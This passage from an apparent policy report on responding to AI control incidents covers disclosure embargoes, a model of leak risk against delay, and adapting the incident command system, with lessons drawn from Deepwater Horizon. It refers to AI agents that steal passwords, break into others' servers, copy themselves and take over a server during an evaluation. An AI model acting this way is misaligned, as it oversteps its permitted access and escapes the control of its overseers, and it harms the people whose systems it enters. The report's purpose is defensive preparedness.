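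The circle included the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm, and large software companies whose products had to change along with the chips. Intel told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help it protect users, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. These reportedly included Chinese customers, whom Intel alerted before the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Of the companies senators questioned, only IBM reported contacting the government before the news was public, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Nobody brought in CERT/CC, whose job is to coordinate such cases.

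Information about the flaws began to appear publicly in November 2017. A report in The Register prompted Google to disclose them on 3 January 2018, six days before the planned date. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, the team behind FreeBSD, a free operating system, had learned of the flaws only in late December and could not tell its users when a fix would be ready. The cloud company DigitalOcean told its customers that Intel's strict embargo had limited its understanding of the possible impact.

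Some of the repairs then caused new problems. Intel's updates made machines unstable, a Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting, and an early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed the complexity of the hardware and, in some cases, the lack of lead time, so informing more people in advance would not have prevented all of these problems. He called the process "reasonably successful" overall, but thought it arguably put too much weight on preventing leaks. He would have accepted a higher risk of early disclosure in order to tell more vendors and at least the US government, and he thought broad cases needed shorter embargoes.

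Sorting the file would have made that easier. FreeBSD's developers needed the technical details to write a fix. CERT/CC and the smaller cloud companies could have prepared with much less, such as the planned date, the kinds of machine affected and the likely loss of speed. Those facts might still have led a few people to look for the flaw, but would not have shown them how to exploit it.

It is safer to time such notices by progress on the repair than by counting back from a publication date that may not hold. Microsoft had a programme that warned qualified governments five days before a disclosure. As Manion pointed out, Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days early, so a warning on that schedule would have come a day late. The whole schedule would also have to be far shorter in an AI incident, because an agent, unlike a chip flaw, may move while people are working on it.

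### The lattice results and the review panel

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It published the results on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to which those cryptographers belong, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG found that the new attack did not threaten current US standards in practice. Against those standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a number with 302 digits) operations on a quantum computer. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest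 security level they could support.

The two weeks of secrecy gave experts time to explain what the result meant before everyone else had to guess. Secrecy wasn't needed to protect anyone from the attack, which was too impractical for criminals to use. This is a sensible use of an embargo when the main danger is misunderstanding, and it passes the test because Anthropic delayed an impressive result and released it with an assessment that played down its practical effect.

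But the bare fact got out first. Nature ran a speculative story on 26 November, and rumours spread over the weekend. Then Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's new website, which listed 21 members and a statement marked "Forthcoming" (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Weis had to clarify that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. The site did not explain how the group chose incidents or published its findings. Knodel (2026) observed in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the existence of a coordinating body as evidence of a catastrophe. The website would have revealed much less if the group had introduced itself at a quiet time, with published rules.

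The rumours about the lattice results were wrong, but AI companies had found something more serious. On 2 December US agencies announced that these companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency did not specify which systems were affected. The agency did urge operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

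This is the sorting method applied to an ongoing case. The public knows that weaknesses exist and what to do about them, while the details stay secret. The secrecy passes the reputation test, since either company could have boasted about the discoveries. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objected that the public has to work from "breadcrumbs". He says the experts who know more have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

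The hardest decision is whether to keep the names of the affected algorithms secret. A name alone could show a capable foreign laboratory where to look. But a company that can replace only some of its systems this year has to guess which ones to start with if it doesn't know the names. It is also unclear when the secrecy should end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will probably take longer, and the two companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Someone else could find the same weaknesses before then and tell nobody. The officials and companies involved should therefore set a date to review the secrecy, even if they cannot yet decide when to end it.

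## Weigh the risk of a leak against the cost of delay

Once a developer has sorted the incident file, it still has to decide how many people to bring in. Each new person might leak information, but might also help end the incident sooner. The model below illustrates how these two effects combine. Its numbers are assumed, because nobody has measured how fast people leak or solve problems in AI incidents.

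### A model with assumed numbers

Let *n* people know the secret, each leaking at a rate of *p* per day, and let the team solve the problem at a rate of *s* per day. On any one day, the chance of a leak is then about *np* and the chance of a solution about *s*. The chance that a leak comes before the solution is

*np* / (*np* + *s*)

and the mean time to a solution is 1/*s* days, if the team keeps working after a leak.

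In the invented case, twenty employees knew about the agent by midnight. Suppose that *s* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.0005, so each of them has a one-in-2,000 chance of leaking on a given day. The table compares this team with two larger ones.

| Team | *n* | *s* | Mean days to a solution | Chance of a leak first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty insiders | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 17% |
| Plus ten well-chosen outsiders | 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 13% |
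| Plus 100 more people | 130 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 37% |

The ten outsiders double the solving rate. Although 50% more people now know the secret, they need to keep it for only half as long, so the risk of a leak falls. The next 100 people save only 0.9 days and raise the chance of a leak by 24 percentage points.

To compare those two numbers, responders can measure the harm from a leak in days of continuing incident, so that a leak as harmful as five more days of the incident counts as five days. Adding the 100 people is worthwhile only if a leak would do less harm than about 3.8 more days of the incident (0.91 divided by 0.241). A leak of the bare fact that something happened might do less harm than that, but a leak of a working attack would probably do far more.

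### When one more person lowers the risk

The chance of a leak depends only on the ratio of *np* to *s*. Adding one person therefore lowers that chance if they raise the solving rate by a fraction greater than 1/*n*, which means they have to contribute more than the average member does now.

For the team of twenty, that means each added person must speed up the work by more than 5%. The two outside researchers in the invented case would together have to speed it up by more than 10%, which seems likely if they have studied this behaviour for a year. In the table, the first ten outsiders sped up the work by 100% when 50% was needed, but the next 100 people sped it up by only 10% when 333% was needed.

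Responders have little idea what *p* is, but they can apply the rule without it. They only need to judge whether the newcomer is more likely to leak than the people already on the team. A newcomer who is twice as likely to leak must contribute twice as much, so terms of access that make a leak less likely also reduce the contribution required.

Someone who doesn't meet the rule may still be worth admitting because of the time they would save. That decision does depend on *p*, and on how much harm a leak would do.

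### How often people leak

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a study in the journal PLOS ONE that tested whether thousands of people could keep a secret such as a faked moon landing. Grimes used three real secrets that had come out: PRISM, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took a high figure for the number of people involved and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out.

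| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a secret kept by about 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of exposure over five years. The rate in the model above is about 750 times Grimes's highest rate and 45,000 times his lowest.

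His paper drew heavy criticism, some of it about the mathematics. In Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already been exposed fell as the people who knew it died. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the risk over time as the number of people who know the secret changes. His results for groups of constant size did not change. An incident team grows, so anyone applying his model to one should use the corrected version.

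Another oddity of his formula is that it allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, however large the group, though this makes no difference for groups as small as an incident team. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used nearly the same leak rate but calculated by the week instead of the year, and found that a secret shared by two million telecoms workers had an even chance of exposure within 5 weeks, compared with about 36 weeks when calculated by the year.

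The data are the more serious problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the headcounts guesswork. The figure for PRISM counts the agency's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew. If 30 people knew, Grimes's method gives a leak rate a thousand times higher, though still well below the one in the model. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added that a sample of exposed secrets leaves out all the secrets that were kept. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret in the usual sense, since its researchers published in medical journals.

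Another philosopher, M Dentith, has objected that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been part of the conspiracy. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions. When responders estimate *n*, they should likewise allow for employees who were never told about an incident but may still come across it.

Counting too many people makes the estimated leak rate too low, and counting only exposed secrets makes it too high. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. A low rate was cautious for his purpose because it favours the conspiracy theorist's case, but relying on it would be reckless for a manager planning a secret response, who could underestimate the chance of a leak.

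The recent embargoes suggest that the leak rate could vary widely. Nature ran its speculative story about the lattice results ten days after Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers. If 100 people knew during those ten days and one of them leaked, the rate was 0.001 per person per day, twice the assumed value. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo held for roughly four months before information began to appear. If 1,000 people knew and one of them leaked, the rate was about 0.000008. Both headcounts are guesses, and Nature's reporters may have pieced the story together without a leak.

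The case for the ten specialists holds at any of these rates, because *p* drops out of the rule, but the case against the 100 extra people depends on the rate. At Grimes's highest rate, admitting them would be worthwhile unless a leak added more than about 1,500 days of harm. If people leak that rarely, fear of ordinary leaks is a poor reason to keep a team small.

### What newcomers cost

Another reason to keep the team small is that adding people can slow the work. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Brooks (1975) stated Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but gave three reasons for it. Experienced members must stop work to train newcomers, the team must divide the task again, and members have more people to keep informed. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else,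 *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The teams of 20, 30 and 130 in the model would have 190, 435 and 8,385 pairs.

Brooks gives the example of a project planned for three people over four months. The first month's work takes two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people doing the planned work. The five trained people then have one month left to do more than seven person-months of work, and the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined.

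The model above leaves out briefing time by assuming that newcomers can help at once. If briefing the ten outsiders stops all other work for two days, the mean time to a solution is 12 days and the chance of a leak is 16%. Both are still lower than with the insiders alone. Adding the outsiders would raise the leak risk if the briefing took longer than about 2.8 days, and would save no time if it took ten days or more. Losing one day to brief the 100 extra people would cancel all the time they save, so adding them would not be worthwhile even if nobody leaked.

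Later research mostly supports Brooks on larger teams. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. After allowing for how closely the developers worked together, it estimated that doubling a team reduces each member's average output by 22% to 30%. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the central analysis on ten projects with four data-extraction tools and also found that output per person fell as teams grew.

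By these figures, doubling a team raises its total output by 40% to 56%, but it would have to more than double the solving rate to lower the risk of a leak. If the twenty insiders brought in twenty similar colleagues, the mean time to a solution would fall from 20 days to 13 or 14, but the chance of a leak would rise from 17% to between 20% and 22%. Newcomers would reduce both the delay and the risk of a leak only if they could contribute more than the present members.

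Very small teams may be an exception. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which total output grew faster than the team, although the effect weakened above ten members. Gote and colleagues warn that such results can come from poor data. All of this research measures the code developers write, which is at best a rough guide to how quickly a team can explain an AI agent's behaviour.

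Whether adding people is worthwhile also depends on the type of work. Brooks accepted that extra people help in proportion to their number when they can divide a task and work without talking to one another. Searching logs for a known pattern is close to that, and the searchers may need to know only the pattern, so a developer could use 100 people while telling very few of them the whole secret. Working out why the agent went to another company's server is much harder to divide.

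### Shared leaks, spies and lasting secrets

The model treats leaks as independent, but one stolen password to the team's chat server could expose everything, however discreet the members are. A reporter or another laboratory could also discover the incident without help from the team. These risks don't grow with *n*, so they strengthen the case for speed. If they add 0.01 per day to the leak rate, the chance of a leak is 29% for the insiders alone and 20% for the team with ten outsiders.

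Existing team members may also become less careful if they think that half the company already knows. If admitting the ten outsiders doubled everyone's leak rate, the chance of a leak would rise to 23%, and admitting them would no longer lower it. Responders should therefore vet the newcomers and also watch for changes in how existing members behave.

This model of leaks also fails for spies. Someone who talks carelessly may do so on any day, so a shorter response gives them fewer chances. A spy, like those inside the Manhattan Project, joins intending to pass on secrets and may do so on the first evening. If one person in 1,000 is a spy, the chance that the team includes at least one is 2% with 20 people, 3% with 30 and 12% with 130, and finishing early doesn't reduce it. On these numbers, adding the ten outsiders still reduces the expected damage from leaks unless a spy does more than about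 3.7 times as much harm as a careless talker. A spy who copied the model weights could easily do that much harm, which is another reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines.

Some leaks do irreversible harm that may be impossible to express in days of delay. If a newcomer would both lower the risk of a leak and save time, responders should admit them however harmful a leak would be. When lowering the risk would take more time and a leak would do irreversible harm, responders should give priority to preventing the leak. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If an agent is copying itself to new machines, the tenth day of delay may do far more harm than the first.

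A more serious objection is that the model includes the risk of a leak only until the team finds a solution, but attack details have to stay secret until most users have installed a fix. If that takes another 30 days, the chance of a leak is 38% for the insiders alone and 45% with the ten outsiders, because ten more people have to stay silent for the extra month. On the assumed numbers, adding the outsiders lowers the risk only if secrecy can end within about eight and a half days of the solution.

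The outside helpers still save ten days, so admitting them is worthwhile unless a leak would do more harm than about 160 days of the incident. But the argument that more helpers mean fewer leaks applies only to secrets that expire quickly. A reusable attack technique should therefore go to fewer people than the rest of the file.

### Choosing without knowing *s*

Responders can't know how fast their own team will solve a problem it doesn't yet understand, or how much an outsider will help. Suppose the ten outsiders have only a 30% chance of doubling the solving rate and otherwise contribute nothing. Admitting them then cuts the mean time to a solution from 20 days to 17, but raises the chance of a leak from 17% to 20%. This would still reduce the expected harm if a leak did less harm than about 88 days of delay. For admitting them to lower the leak risk as well, their chance of doubling the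 rate would have to be at least roughly 64%.

Choosing the right people therefore matters more than estimating *s* precisely. A manager can ask what the team is failing to understand and whether a particular person has solved something similar. If nobody can say what a newcomer would do, that person is more likely to resemble one of the 100 extra people than one of the ten specialists.

Responders also learn about *s* as they work. Suppose a team is equally likely at the start to have all the skills it needs or to lack one of them. Its solving rate is 0.1 per day if it has them all and 0.01 if it lacks one. If it has found no solution after 20 days, the chance that it lacks a skill has risen from 50% to 86%. This lack of progress is a stronger reason to call someone new than 20 days without a leak is to keep the team as it is.

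## Set up one command that outside organisations can join

A specialist called in on the twentieth day needs a supervisor, a briefing and a defined task. Without them, the newcomer will probably interrupt people who are already working and learn either too little or too much. Fire services faced this problem decades before AI developers, with far more newcomers, and built the *incident command system* (ICS), a standard temporary organisation for emergencies. They designed it for coordination, but several of its parts can also help maintain secrecy.

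### How the incident command system works

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people. Later studies found that such responses usually failed because of poor communication and management rather than a lack of crews or engines. Agencies used different words for the same things and wrote separate plans, and some crews went to work without telling anyone. Fire agencies in the region developed the Incident Command System (ICS) during the 1970s. Since 2004, the US government has required agencies to use it to receive federal preparedness funding.

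One *incident commander* sets the objectives and makes the final decisions. The first qualified person to arrive takes the role and hands it to someone more senior if the incident grows. Three officers form the command staff. The public information officer deals with the press and tells the commander what outsiders are saying about the incident. The safety officer looks for dangers to the responders and may stop an unsafe action immediately. The liaison officer is the contact for organisations that are helping or affected but do not share command.

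Below them are four sections. Operations carries out the response, planning gathers information and writes the plan, logistics supplies equipment and communications, and finance and administration handles costs and contracts. The commander opens only the sections that the incident needs. At a small fire, one officer does all these jobs.

Everyone has one supervisor, and each supervisor manages three to seven people, ideally five. This limit, the *span of control*, reduces the coordination work that Brooks described. A commander with five team leaders, each in charge of five people, runs a group of 31 through 30 reporting lines. If all 31 had to coordinate with one another, they would form 465 pairs. People in different teams may still talk, but only their supervisor can give them orders.

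The *incident action plan* usually covers 12 hours. It sets out what the responders want to achieve, who will do each task, how they will communicate and what to do if someone is hurt. Short plans suit an incident that nobody understands yet, because responders re-examine their theory of it twice a day and can catch a mistake.

ICS also includes a role for *technical specialists*, people with rare knowledge who may never have worked in an emergency. They advise a supervisor and have no authority to command others. They usually work in the planning section, though the commander can assign them elsewhere.

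### Fitting secrecy into the structure

Everyone who arrives at an ICS incident signs a check-in list before receiving a task. In an AI incident, the planning section could extend that list into a single log of who knows what. Each entry would give a person's name and employer, the parts of the incident file they have seen, and who approved their access. After a leak, investigators could use the log to narrow down the possible sources. A team that is stuck could use it to find someone who has the information it needs. With such a log, the OpenAI leaders who rebuilt the package server in July might have found the team that saw the agents' message board in May, but only if somebody had entered that sighting. Because the log would also show who knows which secrets, it should be kept on paper or on a machine that the agent can't reach.

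The action plan is harder to reconcile with need-to-know, because it is meant to give everyone the same facts. The standard ICS forms help a little by putting the general objectives on one sheet and each team's assignment on another. People searching logs for a known pattern can receive the objectives and their own assignment without the attack technique. But at least one person in planning should see the whole file, so that someone can notice when two teams each have part of an answer.

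Only the public information officer releases information to the public, and the commander approves it first. When several organisations respond together, their press officers work in a *joint information centre*, where they check facts with one another before any of them speaks publicly.

Outsiders can take part in two ways. An organisation can send a representative to the liaison officer, who passes on what the organisation needs and takes its questions back to the command. This lets the organisation help without joining the chain of command. An individual who will examine evidence joins as a technical specialist, with a supervisor and an entry in the log. In the invented case, the two outside researchers would join as specialists, and the maker of the flawed software would send a representative.

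### Unified command

Several organisations may have authority over the same incident. In a *unified command*, they each name a representative, and the representatives agree on one set of objectives, approve one plan and appoint one head of operations.

That works while they agree. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, explains that US rules for oil spills also provide for disagreement. A Federal On-Scene Coordinator, who is a Coast Guard officer when the spill is in coastal waters, makes the final decision. The state government is also part of the command, as is the "responsible party", usually the company that owns the oil. The company knows its own equipment and will have to pay for the clean-up. If the spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

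An AI incident would need a similar arrangement, because the organisation that caused the harm would also understand the system best. The largest test of the oil-spill arrangement began on 20 April 2010, when BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Oil flowed for 87 days. The president set up a commission to investigate, and its staff reconstructed the response in draft papers that rest partly on confidential interviews.

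### How much oil was flowing

The responders first needed an estimate of how much oil was spilling. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces how the estimates changed.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels of oil per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, from satellite images | 5,000–20,000 |
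| 28 April | Government | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, from a Coast Guard map | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Three scientists, from BP's video of the larger leak | 10,000–50,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–19,000, possibly 25,000 |
| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | The group and the energy secretary's team | 35,000–60,000 |
| 2 August | The group and the energy secretary's team | 62,000 at first, 53,000 by mid-July |

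The figure of 1,000 apparently came from BP without supporting documents. The figure of 5,000 came from an unsolicited one-page email by a scientist at NOAA, the US ocean agency. He left out one of the two leaks, called his figure very rough, and meant it as a warning that the flow was several times the official estimate. His figure then became the official estimate and stayed in place for a month.

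BP controlled the underwater robots, so it also controlled the video and samples. On 12 May it released a thirty-second clip of the larger leak. Within a day, Timothy Crone, Eugene Chiang and Steven Wereley had each used it to estimate the flow. Wereley, a mechanical engineer, used software to track the billows in the plume. Their figures included gas, but even when halved to allow for this, as in the table, they were two to ten times the official estimate. BP replied that nobody could measure the flow accurately. Yet on 1 May it had approached the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about work that would have included a measurement, and then cancelled the work to concentrate on a containment dome. A Woods Hole team measured both leaks with sonar and acoustic sensors on 31 May, and its refined result was 59,200 barrels a day.

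BP had good reasons to limit traffic around the well. Ships and robots were working close together, and a few feet of movement could ruin an operation. BP also had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the leak. The law set civil penalties of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence. Even at the lower rate, a leak of 60,000 barrels a day could bring $55 million a day more in penalties than a leak of 5,000. The staff papers do not establish that BP held back video for this reason. But nobody could have used a clip of the leak to make it worse, so under the test of who could misuse it, there was no reason to keep the video secret.

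On 19 May the government formed the Flow Rate Technical Group, which included Wereley and other scientists from outside government. Its first estimate was still far too low. Some members had calculated maximum flows above 50,000 barrels a day, but the group considered the upper figures unreliable and left them out. One of its teams used a simpler method, based on the amount of oil that a tube in the broken pipe was collecting, and estimated at least 11,000 barrels a day. That was more than twice the official figure, according to the Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing*. The group had the right people but not good enough data, and the estimates became accurate only after the energy secretary's team obtained pressure readings from the well.

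Part of the command had a better estimate from the start. By 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, which someone had written on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle office. Officials never published the figures they were planning for. Responders insist that they scaled the clean-up to the worst case, and the staff could not conclude that the low official estimates had harmed the clean-up. But those estimates may have hindered the attempt to stop the leak.

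### The top kill and the science team

In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. *Stopping the Spill*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that government engineers modelled the procedure using a flow of 5,000 barrels a day. BP's vice president of engineering recalled that it was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000. On 26 May, the day the top kill began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a new estimate would soon put the lower bound of the flow at 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead anyway and gave up after three attempts in three days.

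BP's chief executive had publicly said the procedure had a 60 to 70 percent chance of success, while a contractor working on it privately thought the chance was tiny. *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011) concluded that BP apparently had too little pumping capacity. Several government scientists also came to think the flow had been too strong.

At the time, BP favoured a different explanation, that pressure-relief disks deep in the well had collapsed and let the mud escape sideways. If so, closing the well at the top might force oil out through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP and the government therefore shelved the idea of capping the well and turned to collecting the oil. Planning for a cap resumed in earnest in mid-June, and BP used one to close the well on 15 July. We can't tell how much sooner it would have done so with a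 better estimate in May, because engineers would still have had to check the rock and prepare the equipment. But the error wasted three days and also led the responders to misread the failure.

A team of scientists under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, met BP in Houston on 12 May and afterwards advised mostly by conference call. The national laboratories kept engineers at BP's headquarters throughout. Neither group had a formal role in the unified command. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor, while the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator worked on the third. One of the regulator's staff spent more than two months there without ever dealing with the laboratory engineers. BP supplied data only when asked, so the scientists had to know what to ask for. There was no formal process for requests until mid-June.

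The failed top kill changed the government's relationship with BP. On the night of 28 May, two officials walked into a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. The government began to review the substance of BP's plans, and a letter of 19 June made this a rule.

The scientists' help had drawbacks. BP's engineering chief complained that they slowed the work. At their request, BP put a pressure gauge on the loose cap that was collecting oil, and a robot had to stay attached to the gauge. In this paper, the Commission's staff describe the gauge as probably clogged and perhaps a waste of scarce equipment. But their earlier paper credits a sensor on the same cap with the first accurate estimate of the flow. If both accounts concern the same device, its readings may have been useful before it failed.

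BP's competitors also advised, often on conference calls with thirty or more people and no agenda. One participant learned only later that he had been talking to Chu, and he rarely saw data that were not already public. Some advisers feared legal trouble if their advice went wrong. A liaison officer could have prepared these calls and settled beforehand what each company would be allowed to see.

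### Rules agreed before the pressure rose

Closing the well on 15 July went much better. Beforehand, the government and BP had agreed how long to keep the cap shut for the test, depending on the pressure. A pressure below 6,000 pounds per square inch would mean the well was probably leaking underground, and BP would reopen it within six hours. The test could run for 24 hours if the pressure was between 6,000 and 7,500, and for 48 hours if it was higher.

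The reading was just over 6,600. That afternoon, the government's science advisers agreed that oil was escaping into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. A Coast Guard admiral reminded the officials that they had foreseen such a reading and had agreed to wait 24 hours, and they waited.

That evening a government scientist in Houston photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent the picture to Paul Hsieh, a colleague in California. BP had warned staff that the data were "market sensitive" and told them to share the data only if the procedure strictly required it. Hsieh worked overnight from that one picture and showed that the well could be sound, because the reservoir had lost more pressure than anyone expected. BP reached the same conclusion, and the well stayed shut.

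Hsieh was already on the team studying the well and had a clear need to know, but the data reached him through a colleague's phone. In an AI incident, a phone picture of a transcript might expose a working attack or pass through a service that the agent can read. Responders will take such shortcuts if the approved route is too slow for the decision they face, so the command should have a secure way to get one page of evidence to a known specialist within minutes.

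### Where ICS works and where it struggles

Research on ICS explains some of this unevenness. *The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) studied a large fire department in California and found its command structure much more flexible than the organisation chart suggests. Officers added and removed positions as the fire changed, people switched roles, and authority over a decision could move to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank. Firefighters could also improvise within limits learned in training.

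Members of a fire department have the advantage of training together. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined how search-and-rescue teams used ICS in nine disasters. It concluded that ICS works best among people who already form a community and are meeting demands that are routine for them, and less well when many unfamiliar groups arrive and start organising themselves. *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) compared several US emergencies and found that a formal hierarchy did not remove the difficulties of a network. Coordination suffered when responders were very diverse or disputed who was in charge, and earlier working relationships helped.

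The Gulf states showed the same weakness in 2010. Their officials knew hurricane law, under which the federal government supports a response that the state runs, but the oil-spill plan puts the federal government in charge. Advisers to Louisiana's governor reportedly spent days working out which law applied. According to the Commission's staff, the governor removed the state's designated coordinator about eleven days into the response and took the role himself, so every decision needing the state's agreement had to pass through his office. Federal leaders also bypassed the plan when they took decisions about chemical dispersants away from the regional team that had prepared to make them and gave them to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

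An AI incident would probably resemble the Gulf more than a California fire. The developer's researchers, the cloud provider's engineers and the government's officials may never have met, and AI incidents so far have differed too much for the response to become routine. ICS would still give these groups common terms and one plan, but if they are new to it, they shouldn't expect to use it as flexibly as a fire department does.

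### A chart for an AI incident

In the invented case, the engineer who notices the stolen password is the first incident commander and needs only a few colleagues. By midnight, the response might be organised like this.

| Position | Who fills it | First task | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified command | Incident leads from the developer, the victim and the national cybersecurity agency | Agree on objectives and on who settles disputes | The evidence behind each joint decision |
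| Public information officer | The developer's press chief, working with the others' press staff | Prepare a statement and watch for rumours | Facts cleared for release |
| Safety officer | An engineer outside the developer's product teams | Stop any step that could alert the agent or harm bystanders | Every plan before anyone acts on it |
| Liaison officer | An agency official | Reach the software maker and other organisations at risk | What each organisation needs |
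| Operations | Engineers from the developer, cloud provider and victim | Stop the agent, find copies, replace passwords | Their own assignment |
| Planning | The developer's researchers and the two outside specialists | Explain the behaviour, write the plan, keep the log | Transcripts and attack details |
| Logistics | The developer's IT staff | Set up computers and phones the agent can't reach | Equipment needs only |
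| Finance and administration | Lawyers and contract staff | Arrange terms for newcomers | Names and terms |

The cloud provider starts in operations because it has authority only over its own machines. If copies of the agent turn up across its network, it should have a seat in the unified command. The victim has a seat from the start because it controls the server that the agent entered, and it should see everything about that server. But it may later sue the developer, so it may have to leave the room when the others discuss the developer's training methods. If there were fifty victims, giving each a seat would be unworkable, so they would have to deal with the liaison officer or choose someone to represent them.

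### Who commands when the developer is the cause

The argument for leaving the developer in command is that the government may lack the competence to take over. The offshore regulator had only four or five people in Houston to oversee BP. When senior officials asked what the regulator would do if the government took over, two of its employees said they would hire a major oil company. An agency that took command of an AI incident would probably have to ask the developer's engineers how to stop the model.

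But the developer may face lawsuits and lost customers, and how much it loses depends on how far the agent got. The number of machines the agent reached is like the flow rate in this respect. The Commission's staff suggested overseeing a company more closely on issues where its interest diverges from the public's, and giving it more room where it has the expertise. In an AI incident, the developer would run the work on its own systems, and someone else would measure how many machines the agent reached and whether copies survive. The cloud provider has some of the data for this, though it may also want to keep a large customer.

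The staff also mentioned, without fully considering it, the more radical option of giving an independent person authority to deploy the company's people and equipment. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the appointee would need a good knowledge of the developer's systems before the incident, and few outsiders have that.

A law names the person with final authority over the response to an oil spill. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA tell AI developers to prepare for incidents, shut down undesired activity and notify the government, but they are voluntary, so they cannot put an official in charge. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. The United States also has a 2016 national plan for cyber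 incidents. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that CISA issued a draft update in December 2024. The plan would help when an AI agent breaks into computers, but not every control incident involves a break-in.

Until a law settles who commands, the developer, its cloud providers and the national agency could sign an agreement. The developer's lead would command while the AI agent stays on the developer's own machines. Once it reaches anyone else's machines, the parties would switch to a unified command, and the agency's representative would settle disputes. A private agreement can't create legal powers, and a developer might abandon it under pressure. But it would avoid the kind of delay Louisiana had, when deciding which rules applied took days.

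### Who may order a shutdown

Stopping a test run has little downside, yet OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that an evaluation did not have to stop, and its agents took over a server a week later. The engineer on duty should be able to stop a run without asking a manager, and should not be penalised for a false alarm. Before stopping a run, responders should copy the machine's memory if they can do it quickly, because a shutdown may erase evidence needed for planning.

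Larger shutdowns hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. If a cloud provider switches off a region, a hospital may lose access to its records. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for such escalating measures against a hostile system requires authorisation at the level of national security, whereas operators can install automatic circuit breakers now with relatively little political difficulty. Neither covers the case in between, where a cloud provider sees what may be a copy of the agent in another customer's account and has an hour to act.

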